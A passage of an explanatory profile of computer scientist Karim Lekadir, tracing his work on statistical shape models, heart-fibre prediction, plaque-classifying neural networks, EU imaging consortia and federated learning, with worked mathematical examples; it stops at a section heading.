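# Karim Lekadir: career in medical image computing and artificial intelligence in medicine

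## Who is Karim Lekadir, and what did he learn to do as a student?

Karim Lekadir is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence in medicine, much of it for reading medical scans. ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies, funds his research professorship at the University of Barcelona. He is the first author of FUTURE-AI, a guideline on trustworthy AI in health care that The BMJ published in 2025. According to ICREA, he also won a European Research Council grant to develop AI for places that lack medical equipment, data and specialists.

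He trained in medical image computing, the use of algorithms to extract measurements and diagnoses from scans such as magnetic resonance (MRI), CT and ultrasound. A computer receives a scan as a grid of grey values. Before it can work out how much blood a heart pumps, or how thick an artery wall has become, a person or program has to mark which part of the image belongs to which organ or tissue. This is called segmentation, and most of Lekadir's early work was about it. Traditionally, a trained person traces the outlines by hand, slice by slice. This is slow, and two people tracing the same artery will draw different outlines, as will one person tracing it twice. These differences can prevent a doctor from telling whether a treatment has slightly shrunk the deposits in an artery wall.

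Between 2006 and 2008, while he was a doctoral student, Lekadir published four papers at the annual conference of MICCAI, the international society for medical image computing and computer-assisted intervention.

### Mathematics, engineering and a first job in London

Most of the dates in Lekadir's career come from the curriculum vitae he placed on ICREA's site. Imperial College London's repository confirms his doctorate, its year and its supervisor. The only other support for his earlier degrees is ICREA's brief mention that he studied in France and Germany.

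He studied mathematics and computer science at the Université de Bourgogne from 1996 to 1998, then engineering at SupMéca in Paris from 1999 to 2001. In 1999 a European studentship took him to Mannheim, where he programmed a quality-control database for EvoBus, Daimler's bus-making arm. He spent the last year of his engineering degree, 2000 to 2001, in Germany as an Erasmus exchange student at RWTH Aachen, one of six students out of 102 at his school to win a place. French is his first language, and he also lists fluent English and Spanish and intermediate German and Berber.

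None of this was medical. His master's dissertation at the Université de Montpellier II (2001 to 2002), titled "Robust skeletonisation of three-dimensional objects", was the first hint of his later work. Skeletonisation reduces a solid shape to its centre lines. For example, it can reduce a branching blood vessel to the curves that run down the middle of its branches. Doing this robustly is difficult because a small bump on the surface can create a false branch in the skeleton. His doctorate dealt with the related problem of describing a shape compactly without letting one faulty spot distort the whole description.

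In 2003 Lekadir joined Imperial College London as a software developer, in a medical imaging laboratory named after the Royal Society and the Wolfson Foundation. He worked there until 2004, where he helped develop CMRtools, a program for taking measurements from cardiovascular magnetic resonance (CMR) scans, which are MRI scans of the heart and blood vessels. CMRtools later became a commercial product, and Lekadir says it has reached more than 250 clinical centres worldwide.

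He began his PhD at Imperial in 2005 under Guang-Zhong Yang, whose group was already building statistical models of the heart's shape. *Statistical modelling of complex topological shapes with application to cardiovascular imaging* (2004), a thesis Yang had recently supervised, used such a model to segment moving images of the heart. Lekadir therefore joined a research programme that was already using these models, which had a known weakness.

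### The statistical shape model

The method he learned came from the University of Manchester. Earlier computer-drawn outlines could bend into almost any smooth curve, so a smudge in the image could pull them into a shape no organ has. In *Active Shape Models*, Cootes, Taylor and colleagues (1995) proposed that an outline should bend only in ways that real examples do. Neural networks have since replaced such methods for most segmentation.

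They start with a set of training images on which a person has marked the same anatomical landmarks in every patient. In a two-dimensional image, n landmarks describe the patient's organ as a list of 2n coordinates, written x. The software shifts, rotates and scales the lists to align them as closely as possible, then averages them to get the mean shape, x̄.

What is left after that is the way patients differ from the average. Landmarks do not vary independently: in a wide heart, the points on both sides sit further out together. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds these joint movements and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for. The leading ones become the columns of a matrix P, and any plausible shape is then roughly

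x ≈ x̄ + Pb

where b is a short list of numbers giving how far to go along each joint movement. If the i-th number in b has variance λᵢ across the training patients, the usual rule keeps it between −3√λᵢ and +3√λᵢ, which is three standard deviations either way. Beyond that the shape stops resembling anything in the training set.

In *An Introduction to Active Shape Models*, Cootes (2000) reduced 266 coordinates in a model of the human face to 36 numbers and kept 98% of the variation. The movements often make anatomical sense. Cootes and colleagues analysed 66 sets of heart outlines that a cardiologist had drawn on ultrasound images. The first component changed the width of the heart and the second changed the wall between its two lower chambers, although nobody had programmed the software to look for either.

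To segment a new scan, an active shape model search fits this model to the image in a loop:

1. Place the mean shape roughly over the organ.
2. At each landmark, look along a short line at right angles to the outline, and pick the spot whose grey values best match those around that landmark in the training images.
3. Find the position, angle, size and b that bring the model as close as possible to all the spots just picked, by minimising the sum of the squared distances.
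4. Pull any number in b that has left its limits back inside them, then return to step 2, until the outline stops moving.

### How one bad landmark spoils the fit

Step 3 relies on every spot picked in step 2 being correct. Cootes himself pointed out that if some of the spots are wrong, the sum of squares no longer measures how good the fit is. Wrong spots are common in MRI of arteries, because moving blood leaves bright patches that look like edges. A landmark placed on one of these false edges is an outlier. Squaring gives it great weight, since one landmark that is 10 mm off adds as much to the sum as a hundred that are each 1 mm off.

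A triangle shows how one wrong landmark can distort the fit. Suppose the true landmarks are A at (0,0), B at (4,0) and C at (0,3), the model has exactly this shape, and the search wrongly puts C at (0,6). The least-squares fit makes the model 38% too large and turns it 10 degrees clockwise, which moves A and B out of place even though the search had found them correctly. The largest gap between the fitted model and the landmarks found in the image is then at A (1.2 units) rather than at C (0.96), so a program that discarded the worst-fitting landmark would discard a correct one.

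So the program must remove the outlier landmarks before the position, angle and size of the fit are reliable, but it normally needs those three values to identify the outliers.

### Measuring landmarks against one another

In *Medical image segmentation and analysis using statistical shape modelling and inter-landmark relationships*, Lekadir (2009) introduced inter-landmark descriptors, which record how landmarks lie relative to one another rather than where each one lies. One simple kind is a ratio of distances between three landmarks i, j and k: r = d(i,j) / d(j,k). Moving or turning the shape doesn't change the distances, and scaling it multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The program can therefore compare a new patient's ratios with those of the training patients without first estimating the shape's position, angle or size.

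Here is the triangle again, first doubled in size and then with C misplaced:

| Shape | AB | BC | CA | AB/BC | BC/CA | CA/AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (0,0), (4,0), (0,3) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 0.75 |
| Doubled: (0,0), (8,0), (0,6) | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 0.75 |
| C misplaced: (0,0), (4,0), (0,6) | 4 | 7.21 | 6 | 0.55 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

C sits at (0,6) in both altered triangles, so its coordinates alone cannot separate a bigger organ from a mistake. The ratios can.

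Three landmarks are still not enough to tell which one is misplaced, because all three ratios have changed. A fourth landmark, D, at (4,3) makes this possible. The four points form four triangles, and misplacing C changes the three that contain it but not ABD. C can be identified because all three of its triangles have changed, while A, B and D each have one out of three that hasn't.

Lekadir and Yang (2006), in *Carotid Artery Segmentation Using an Outlier Immune 3D Active Shape Models Framework*, did the same thing with hundreds of landmarks. For every ratio, they calculated a tolerance interval from the training patients, centred on the mean and a set number of standard deviations wide. A triangle counts as sound if all its ratios fall inside their intervals, and a landmark's score is the share of its triangles that are sound. The program discards the landmark with the lowest score, updates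 the other scores, and repeats until every remaining landmark scores close to 1. It then moves each discarded landmark to where its ratios to the good ones are most normal, adjusts it slightly to the local grey values, and finally runs the usual fit. The next round of step 2 also uses the scores to steer the search away from places that would make no geometrical sense.

### What the tests on arteries showed

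The method was first used on the carotid artery in the neck, where doctors want to track the build-up of plaque, the fatty deposit behind many strokes. Lekadir, Merrifield and colleagues presented an early version at a 2006 conference on magnetic resonance, in *Robust Image Segmentation through Outlier Handling Application to Automatic Plaque Burden Assessment*. They measured the volume of ten people's arteries with an average error of 3.4% compared with an expert's tracing.

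The main publication is *Outlier Detection and Handling for Robust 3-D Active Shape Models Search*, by Lekadir, Merrifield and Yang (2007), published in *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. They tested the ratio method on MRI of two quite different structures: the carotid artery and the muscle borders of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. They reported that the method could handle a large share of wrong landmarks, however far out of place they were.

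In the 2006 MICCAI paper, a companion to the journal article, Lekadir and Yang used 25 carotid datasets, each with 20 slices around the point where the artery forks and 272 landmarks placed by an expert. They tested the method on each dataset in turn after training it on the other 24. In one experiment they deliberately introduced errors into the expert's landmarks, and the method worked until about half of them were wrong. With a quarter of them wrong, it made no difference whether the errors were small or as large as 9.25 mm, because the method counts a ratio outside its interval as one failure no matter how far outside it is.

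On the real scans, the average error at the artery's outer wall was 0.33 mm for the original active shape model and 0.11 mm for the full new method. Only part of this improvement came from the inter-landmark ratios, because the paper also used a second type of MRI image, which is sensitive to the speed of the blood and so helps to tell blood from vessel wall. Adding those images alone cut the error to 0.17 mm, roughly three quarters of the total gain, and outlier handling then cut it to 0.11 mm.

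The comparison was also fairly undemanding. Lekadir and Yang cited four earlier attempts to protect active shape models from outliers, but they tested their method only against the original, unprotected version. The tests with spoiled landmarks are better evidence for the core idea, because their results depended only on the ratios.

### From the computer's mistakes to the patient's heart

The scans and expert tracings for the carotid work came from Niall Keenan and the cardiologist Dudley Pennell, both of the cardiovascular magnetic resonance unit at the Royal Brompton Hospital in London. The two then co-authored work with Lekadir on a more ambitious problem, the motion of the heart muscle.

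In *Shape Based Myocardial Contractility Analysis Using Multivariate Outlier Detection*, Lekadir, Keenan and colleagues (2007) used the outlier test to find signs of disease, whereas the carotid papers had used it to find errors by the software. They recorded how landmarks on the left ventricle move relative to one another, learned the normal range of that motion from training samples, and then looked in new patients for places where the motion fell outside that range, which may be patches of muscle that no longer contract properly. They tried this on 50 subjects and called the results promising.

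Lekadir, Keenan, Pennell and Yang published the full version in 2011 as *An Inter-Landmark Approach to 4-D Shape Extraction and Interpretation*. The fourth dimension is time, because the software follows the borders of the heart muscle through the heartbeat and then locates the parts that move abnormally.

A standard statistical shape model has trouble with this task because each number in b moves all the landmarks at once, and the model can only take on shapes like those it was trained on. If an otherwise normal heart has one weak patch, the model will tend to smooth out the abnormality, which is a serious fault when that is what the doctor is looking for. Inter-landmark descriptors break the single global constraint into many small ones, so the program can loosen those around the weak patch and keep the rest. On 50 subjects, Lekadir and colleagues found that their method adapted better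 than existing shape models to differences in motion and image quality.

They described 50 subjects as a relatively large dataset, which was probably true for hand-traced heart scans at that time. For comparison, a 2021 paper on Lekadir's publication list uses data from 19,408 people.

The thesis also covered step 1 of the search, the rough placement of the model. Cootes had shown that an active shape model can fail if it starts too far from its target; in one of his examples, it found only half of a face. At MICCAI in 2008, Lekadir and Yang presented a way to place the model automatically and to choose better spots in step 2. Outside the thesis, Lekadir applied related statistical tools to fluorescence images of tissue. He also worked with the heart surgeon Magdi Yacoub's group on an MRI study of how the heart changes shape after surgeons remove part of an overgrown inner wall.

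Lekadir received his PhD from Imperial in 2009. He also held a research post there that began in 2008 and had ended by January 2011, when the heart-motion paper came out.

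## What did he work on in London, Barcelona and Stanford before leading a laboratory?

Lekadir was a research associate in Imperial's Department of Computing from 2008 to 2010. He taught computer vision to master's students and sat on the local organising committee for MICCAI 2009 in London. He also wrote two papers with L. Wang and Yang. One, published in 2010, was on shape models that adapt to each new patient. The other, published in 2013 after he had left London, was on segmentation by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward.

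### Barcelona and Alejandro Frangi

In 2011 he moved to Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona on a Juan de la Cierva fellowship, which the Spanish science ministry gives to researchers in the first years after their doctorate. He stayed until 2015. His main collaborator was Alejandro Frangi, an Argentine-born engineer who directed the university's centre for computational imaging and simulation. Frangi took up a professorship in Sheffield in October 2011, but the two kept publishing together, and Frangi is the second author of the FUTURE-AI guideline.

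One early joint paper, *Inter-point Procrustes* (2012), also co-written by Yang, continued the thesis work of comparing shapes through the relations between their points. It had little influence, with no citations by February 2024 according to *List of Publications by Year* (2024), the page on Lekadir in the citation index Exaly. Most of the work with Frangi had a different aim. The software in the thesis had to find the shape of an organ, whereas Lekadir now took the shape as known and used it to predict something that the scan doesn't show.

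### Predicting heart fibres from heart shape

Heart muscle is made of fibres, and the electrical wave that sets off each beat travels faster along them than across them. To simulate a patient's heartbeat, for example when planning a pacemaker, a program needs the direction of the fibres at every point in the walls of the two ventricles. Ordinary MRI shows the walls but not the fibres. Diffusion tensor imaging (DTI), a type of MRI that measures how water moves through tissue, can reveal them because water moves more easily along a fibre than across it. These movements are microscopic, though, and the beating of a living heart obscures them. The best data therefore come from hearts outside the body, which can lie still in the scanner.

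Lekadir, Pashaei and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Personalized modeling of cardiac electrophysiology using shape-based prediction of fiber orientation* that, without such scans, most simulations had relied on the Streeter model. In this model, the fibres turn steadily from the inner surface of the wall to the outer one, in much the same way in every heart. Lekadir and Frangi tried to learn from DTI scans how fibre orientation varies with the shape of the ventricles, and then to predict it in a new heart from shape alone.

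Even averaging fibre directions takes some care, because a fibre has no front or back. In a flat slice, angles of 1° and 179° describe fibres only 2° apart, but their ordinary average is 90°, almost at right angles to both. Lekadir, Ghafaryasl and colleagues (2011), in *Predictive modeling of cardiac fiber orientation using the Knutsson mapping*, dealt with this by converting each direction into a set of numbers, with similar directions getting similar numbers. In two dimensions, this amounts to doubling the angle. The two fibres become arrows at 2° and 358°, which average to 0°, and halving that gives the correct fibre direction, also 0°. In three dimensions, the mapping needs five numbers per fibre.

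The full method is in *Statistical personalization of ventricular fiber orientation using shape predictors*, by Lekadir, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2014). It uses partial least squares regression, a relative of the principal component analysis behind statistical shape models. Write x for the list of numbers that describes a heart's shape and y for the fibre orientation at one place in the muscle. Principal component analysis looks only at x, and picks the weights w (scaled to length 1) for which

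var(wᵀx)

is largest, so it finds the ways in which hearts differ most. Partial least squares picks w together with a second set of weights c, also of length 1, to maximise

cov(wᵀx, cᵀy)

and so finds the differences in shape that go with differences in fibre orientation. Suppose that hearts differ mainly in size, that size has no bearing on the fibres, and that wall thickness does. Principal component analysis would put size first and partial least squares would put thickness first. The program then predicts the fibres of a new heart from its scores wᵀx. Lekadir and colleagues chose these predictors separately for each location in the muscle, because the features of shape that matter near the tip of the heart may not matter near the top.

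They tested the method on the hearts of ten dogs and reported accuracy 11.4% better than that of the average fibre model, which gives every heart the same mean orientations. The gain is modest, and a relative figure doesn't show how many degrees off the predicted fibres are. The sample also limits what the method could learn, since ten hearts can differ from their average in at most nine independent ways, and human hearts may differ in others. Still, the average model is a fair baseline, and beating it means that the shape of a dog's heart carries some information about its fibres.

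### Does a better fibre map give a better simulation?

In a companion paper, *Effect of statistically derived fiber models on the estimation of cardiac electrical activation* (2014), Lekadir, Pashaei and colleagues simulated the electrical wave in ten dog hearts, some normal and some failing, and compared when it reached each part of the muscle under different fibre maps. They did this for the heart's natural rhythm and for biventricular pacing, in which a pacemaker stimulates both ventricles.

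With the predicted fibres, estimates of local activation times were on average 53.7% better than with rule-based fibres. The simulated activation patterns were also close to those produced with fibres measured by DTI.

The 53.7% and 11.4% gains measure different things against different baselines. Some of the larger gain probably comes from replacing a general rule with data from real dog hearts, which an average fibre map would also do. The 11.4% therefore better indicates how much an individual's shape adds. The standard of comparison was itself a simulation, so the study can't show how closely any of the fibre maps would reproduce the electrical activity of a living heart.

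The problem remains, and later work has addressed it with a different method. In *Deep Learning Prediction of Left Ventricular Fiber Orientation*, Tchuem Tchuente, Cedilnik and colleagues note that DTI of the heart still takes too long for use on individual patients in the clinic. They predict the fibre orientation with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

### Bones, spines and a competition

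Lekadir and Frangi also tried the idea on bone. The inside of a bone is a mesh of tiny struts whose density and direction help determine how much load the bone can bear. The struts are too fine for most hospital scanners to show. In 2015 Lekadir and Frangi published papers on predicting this structure in vertebrae and, from the bone's shape and density, in the thigh bone. A 2016 paper estimated it in children from the texture of MRI scans.

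The work on the spine also included segmentation. Frangi led Pompeu Fabra's part of MySpine, a €3.9 million European project that ran from 2011 to 2014 and aimed to simulate how a spinal treatment would turn out in a particular patient. A vertebra is hard to represent with a statistical shape model because it has a solid, rounded body with thin bony projections, called processes, behind it. *Accurate segmentation of vertebral bodies and processes using statistical shape decomposition and conditional models* (2015), by Marco Pereañez, Lekadir and colleagues, splits the vertebra into parts and models how the parts depend on one another. A second 2015 paper, with Isaac Castro-Mateos as first author, models the spaces between neighbouring bones. Like the thesis, both papers replace one constraint on the whole shape with several smaller ones.

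Lekadir and Frangi supervised two doctoral students together at Pompeu Fabra, Pereañez and Xènia Albà. Pereañez's thesis was about making shape models larger, dividing them up and fitting them to individuals. It covered ways to merge existing models, which is useful when hospitals can't pool their scans. Albà worked on automatic analysis of heart MRI for studies of whole populations. In 2016, with Lekadir as senior author, she published an algorithm that uses a generic shape model to segment highly abnormal hearts. Such models tend to smooth out the abnormalities in these hearts. Lekadir dates both doctorates to 2016, while Frangi, who lists himself as first supervisor and Lekadir as second, dates both vivas to 2017.

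The four also entered a competition at MICCAI 2015 in Munich. Entrants had to determine from the shape of the left ventricle whether a person had suffered a myocardial infarction, a heart attack that kills part of the muscle. Lekadir's team used partial least squares again, this time with the diagnosis in place of the fibre orientation, to find the shape features associated with infarction. Lekadir lists first place in the challenge and an award for the best challenge paper.

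### How Stanford and the Computer Vision Center fit together

Lekadir lists two posts for 2016 to 2017, one as a visiting postdoctoral researcher in Stanford's radiology department and the other as a Marie Curie research fellow at the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona. ICREA also mentions his time at Stanford.

His positions at Stanford and the Computer Vision Center were very probably two halves of one fellowship. The European Commission and ACCIÓ, the Catalan government's agency for business innovation, funded it jointly, and the main paper from this period acknowledges European grant 600388. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, that grant funded a scheme with an "outgoing + return" option, which let a researcher living in Catalonia spend a year at a centre abroad and then a year at a Catalan technology centre. ACCIÓ's leaflet for the scheme, which it called TECNIOspring,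 advertised two-year employment contracts. Stanford would then have been the year abroad and the Computer Vision Center the year back. The exact months are uncertain, and the return phase may have been shorter than planned, since his next fellowship also began in 2017.

### A neural network for carotid plaque

At Stanford he returned to the carotid artery, the subject of his first papers. His doctoral software had measured how much plaque an artery contained. He now wanted to determine from ultrasound images what the plaque was made of, because a plaque with a large core of fat under a thin fibrous cap is more likely to rupture and cause a stroke than one that is mostly fibrous or calcified. Ultrasound is cheap and widely available, but its images are noisy and the plaques in them are small.

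*A Convolutional Neural Network for Automatic Characterization of Plaque Composition*, by Lekadir, Galimzianova and colleagues (2017), had co-authors in both of the fellowship's locations. Alfiia Galimzianova, Daniel Rubin and Sandy Napel were at Stanford. Petia Radeva and Laura Igual were at the University of Barcelona and the Computer Vision Center, and others were at medical research institutes in Barcelona and Lleida.

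Earlier programs for this task needed a person to decide in advance which features of the image to measure, or which levels of brightness to treat as fat, fibre or calcium. A convolutional neural network learns its own features. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies every grey value x under the grid by the matching weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and sets anything negative to zero:

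output = max(0, Σwx + b)

Later layers apply the same operation to the outputs of earlier ones, so their filters can respond to combinations of edges and textures. The weights are learned in training rather than set by hand. Training starts with arbitrary weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the number of wrong answers.

Lekadir and colleagues trained and tested their network on about 90,000 small patches cut from carotid ultrasound images in which experts had characterised the plaque. The network assigns a tissue to each spot in a plaque, and a program can then add up the area of each tissue. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, these areas correlated at about 0.90 with the clinical assessment for the fatty core, the fibrous cap and the calcified tissue.

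This is a good result for such noisy images, but it is weaker than it sounds. The 90,000 patches came from only about 50 images, and patches from the same plaque look alike, so they contain much less variety than 90,000 unrelated patches would. All the data came from one database, so the study does not show how well the network would work with another hospital's scanner. Correlation can also miss systematic errors. A network that always doubled the true area of fat would score a perfect 1. The network learned to agree with experts reading ultrasound, who can be wrong about what is in a plaque, and the study did not test whether the network's answers help to predict strokes.

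The plaque paper was widely cited. Exaly had found 156 citations to it by February 2024, compared with 23 for the main 2014 paper on heart fibres.

### What learned features cost

When the carotid software of 2006 rejected a landmark, a doctor could check the decision by measuring a few distances. The heart-fibre model was harder to follow, but one could still draw the change in shape that each predictor represented. The plaque network offers nothing comparable, because what it learned is spread over a great many weights, hardly any of which means anything on its own. When it labels a dark patch as fat, a doctor can compare the label with an expert's but can't easily find out what led to it.

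This was still an active problem eight years later. In *Transfer learning with class activation maps in compositions driving plaque classification*, Liapi, Loizou and colleagues (2025) wrote that how such networks perceive plaque needs further investigation. They examined which plaque tissues influence a network using class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to its output. These maps can reveal that a network relies on something outside the plaque, but they don't show which features of the highlighted parts mattered.

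Lekadir continued to use other methods alongside neural networks. In 2017 he returned to Pompeu Fabra on a Ramón y Cajal fellowship, a Spanish ministry grant for more experienced scientists, which he took with him to the University of Barcelona in 2019. Much of his work in those two years was in radiomics, which computes many predefined measurements of an organ's size, shape and texture and uses machine learning to select the useful ones. With Irem Cetin, Napel and others he applied it to heart MRI, first for diagnosis in general and then to look for the effects of high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In the title of a talk he gave in London in October 2017, he asked whether radiomics could be an alternative to deep learning.

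Radiomics makes a diagnosis partly explainable. Every measurement has a name and a formula, so a doctor can see which ones led to the diagnosis. Some, such as the volume of a ventricle, are easy to understand. But many texture measurements have no obvious anatomical meaning, so knowing that one of them decided the diagnosis may not tell a cardiologist much.

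## How did he build the AI in medicine laboratory in Barcelona, and what does it do?

Lekadir joined the Department of Mathematics and Computer Science at the University of Barcelona. He kept his Ramón y Cajal post until 2022, when he became an associate professor, and he has held his ICREA chair since 2024. ICREA chooses its professors in a competition open to researchers from any country, employs them itself on permanent contracts, and places them at a Catalan university or institute mainly to do research, whereas ordinary professors work for the university and also have to teach.

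His group is the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Lab (BCN-AIM). Neither his CV nor his official biographies give a founding date. It existed by 23 January 2020, when the University of Barcelona called him the lab's director in a press release, *EarlyCause new H2020 project to investigate the lifelong effects* (2020). He probably founded it soon after he arrived.

### How European grants paid for the group

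Most of the group's money came from EU grants to consortia of universities, hospitals and companies. The members of a consortium apply together, and each hires its own researchers with its share of the grant. One member, the project coordinator, manages the consortium and reports to the European Commission.

Lekadir lists 22 grants, and the University of Barcelona's shares add up to just over €15 million. The five grants in this table totalled about €35 million, of which the university received €4.6 million, or 13%.

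| Project | Start | Total (€ million) | University of Barcelona (€ million) | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| euCanSHare | 2018 | 5.4 | 0.69 | Sharing data on heart disease |
| EarlyCause | 2020 | 6.0 | 0.68 | Early-life stress and later illness |
| EuCanImage | 2020 | 10.0 | 1.28 | Cancer scans for AI |
| RadioVal | 2022 | 5.8 | 0.80 | Predicting response to breast cancer treatment |
| DataTools4Heart | 2022 | 7.7 | 1.18 | Reusing hospital heart records |

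In his official biographies, ICREA has given the number of EU projects he has worked on as a principal investigator as 12, 18 and 20, probably because it wrote them at different times. His CV supports 20, since 20 of the 22 grants it lists include EU money. GenAIMIX, a 2026 grant that isn't on the CV, would make 21.

He has coordinated far fewer. The CV lists him as coordinator of ten of the EU grants, but two of these, AIMIX and AIFIX, are European Research Council (ERC) grants, which go to an individual researcher. Two others have coordinators elsewhere. Maastricht University leads COMPASS-AI, according to *COMPASS-AI*, a page from the European Institute for Biomedical Imaging Research (EIBIR). For AIXPERT, a project on explainable AI, CORDIS lists the coordinator's address in Maroussi, Greece. The remaining six are the five in the table and AFRICAI-RI, which is building shared infrastructure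 for medical imaging in Africa. ICREA's two higher counts also list him as coordinator of six.

### What euCanSHare delivered

The first of these projects was the most ambitious. In *La máquina que predice quién enfermará*, a 2019 article in El País, Domínguez described a plan to join 35 databases of heart patients from Europe and Canada, covering a million people. Lekadir said his team would combine genetic data with images of the heart to try to predict who would have a heart attack.

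The project mainly built a catalogue that describes what each study measured and how researchers can request the data, along with tools for requesting access and running analyses. Without it, a researcher who needs, say, heart scans of smokers has to contact one study after another to find out which have them. But the catalogue, which covers a million people's records, offers much less than a database of those records would, because the people running each study still decide who may use its data.

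It also fell somewhat short of the plan. The University of Barcelona's *Call for cardiovascular scientists to contribute data to multinational platform* (2021) mentioned more than a million people in 35 studies, but reported that the catalogue then covered 310,000 people in 30 studies. The final version, released in May 2023, had 33 studies, 173 datasets and 89,568 variables, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. CORDIS gives no final number of people. It mentions several publications from studies that tried out the platform, but no working tool for predicting heart attacks.

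### Cancer scans, early stress and hospital records

EuCanImage collected scans from 25,000 new cases of breast, bowel and liver cancer across Europe, according to CORDIS's *Cancer imaging data key to diagnostic AI tools*. Another CORDIS summary gives a total of more than 30,000 cases in the repository, including datasets from outside the project. The FUTURE-AI guideline also came out of EuCanImage.

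EarlyCause, which had little to do with imaging, studied why people who suffer severe stress before birth or in early childhood are more likely to develop depression, heart disease and diabetes together. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* reports that adult mice had badly impaired hearts if they had experienced trauma soon after birth. In children, the researchers found that early stress was associated with more emotional problems and more body fat. The mouse experiments are stronger evidence that early stress causes harm, because the researchers controlled the stress, but its effects may differ in people.

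With RadioVal, which ran until 31 August 2026, Lekadir returned to radiomics, which he had taken up in 2017. Some women with breast cancer receive chemotherapy before surgery to shrink the tumour, but it doesn't work for all of them, and those it doesn't help still suffer the side effects. The project aimed to test in several countries whether measurements from MRI scans could predict who would benefit. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on RadioVal, the project had prepared more than 1,500 cases from public datasets by February 2024 while it waited for data from its own hospitals.

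DataTools4Heart uses written records as well as measurements. Doctors at the eight participating hospitals write in seven languages, so the software has to put the records into a common form before anyone can analyse them together. By March 2024 the consortium had installed its system for joint training at four hospitals and tried it there on public data, according to the project's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS. The consortium presented the platform to cardiologists at the European Society of Cardiology's congress on 31 August 2026, in the session *A deep dive into our federated learning platform*.

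### Why a model fails in the next hospital

One technical reason to collect data from so many places is that a network trained to segment scans from one hospital often does worse on scans from another.

Grey values in MRI have no fixed unit, so the same muscle can look brighter on one maker's scanner than on another's. This can make a neural network miss features. For example, a filter in a convolutional network might output max(0, Σwx + b), with b = −6. If Σwx is 10 at the edge of the heart, the output is 4 and the filter detects the edge. On a scanner whose grey values are half as large, Σwx is 5, so the output is max(0, −1) = 0 and the filter misses the edge. Rescaling the image can correct a simple difference like this, but differences in contrast between tissues, slice thickness or patients are harder to correct.

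The M&Ms (multi-centre, multi-vendor and multi-disease) challenges tested this on heart scans. Fourteen teams entered the first one, at MICCAI in 2020. The organisers, who included Lekadir and his doctoral student Víctor Campello, tested the entries partly on scans from a make of scanner that was missing from the training data. They concluded that artificially varying the brightness and contrast of the training images helped, but that unfamiliar scanners remained a problem. For *Federated nnU-Net for Privacy-Preserving Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), Skorupko, Avgoustidis and colleagues merged the data from two M&Ms challenges and removed the duplicates, which left 543 scans from five institutions, made on Siemens, GE, Philips and Canon machines.

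The laboratory built MAMA-MIA, a breast cancer dataset of 1,506 scans taken before chemotherapy. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2024) gathered the scans from four public collections and describe them in *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations*. Scans in the smallest collection had about 60 slices, while those from Duke University had about 169 thinner ones. Only 163 scans came with an expert's outline of the tumour.

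Garrucho and colleagues trained a network on 331 outlined scans and had it draw provisional outlines for the rest, because drawing those from scratch would have taken very long. Sixteen specialists, with nine years of experience on average, then checked and corrected the provisional outlines. The network's outlines had a mean Dice score of 0.83 against the reference outlines. The Dice score is twice the volume two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so 1 means a perfect match.

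That 0.83 comes from cross-validation within the 331 scans, 251 of which were from Duke, so it doesn't measure how good the provisional outlines were in the other collections. Garrucho and colleagues also acknowledge that the provisional outlines may have biased the final ones. A specialist may leave a plausible outline alone even if they would have drawn the edge a little differently. A new network may therefore score well on MAMA-MIA partly because it draws outlines the way the old one did. Still, the dataset is far larger than the few hundred cases most earlier studies used, and anyone can use it to compare methods.

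### Training together without moving the scans

MAMA-MIA was possible because its scans were already public. Most scans are not public, and privacy law often prevents hospitals from sharing them. The laboratory addresses this mainly through federated learning, in which hospitals train one model together by exchanging its parameters while the scans stay where they are. Lekadir lists first place in a 2021 MICCAI challenge on federated tumour segmentation.

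The standard method, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own patients.
3. Each hospital sends the changed parameters back.
4. The server averages them and starts the next round with the result.

If hospital k has nₖ cases and ends the round with parameters θₖ, and there are n cases in all, the new shared model is

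θ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) θₖ

Suppose three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 cases, and one weight in the network ends the round at 2, 4 and 5 respectively. Its new value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4, whereas a plain average would be 3.67. Weighting hospitals by cases makes sense if patients and scanners are alike across hospitals. But if the hospital with 100 cases has an unusual scanner, the shared model will mostly learn from the other two and may fail there.

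Skorupko and colleagues adapted this to nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that configures itself. It records the sizes, spacing and brightness of the training images in what its developers call a fingerprint, then designs a network to suit them. This is a problem in a federation because each hospital's images lead to a different network, and the server can't average networks whose parts don't match. nnU-Net designed a network with eight stages for the Duke scans, but one with seven for each of the other three collections in MAMA-MIA.

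One solution in the paper is to combine the fingerprints before training. Each hospital sends its fingerprint to the server, which merges them and returns the result, so the hospitals normally all design the same network. The merging is approximate. For example, the server estimates the spread of brightness by taking a weighted average of the hospitals' standard deviations. If two equally large hospitals each have a standard deviation of 10, but means of 100 and 200, the estimate is 10, while the true standard deviation for all the images together is about 51.

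The alternative is to let the networks differ and average only the layers that have the same dimensions at every hospital. Each hospital keeps its own version of the other layers. In Skorupko and colleagues' formula, every hospital counts equally, whatever its size, so the shared weight in the example above would become 3.67.

Skorupko and colleagues tested both methods on breast, heart and fetal images, in six datasets from 18 institutions. The datasets included 574 breast scans that EuCanImage had obtained from hospitals in Poland, Lithuania and Spain. Both methods consistently did better than networks that each centre trained alone, which is good evidence that hospitals can gain from training together even when their images differ. The final training took place on a single computer cluster that imitated the separate hospitals, so the results are weaker evidence that the system is ready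 for daily use. The team also ran the software on four ordinary computers with modest graphics cards, to resemble conditions in poorer countries.

### What can still leak

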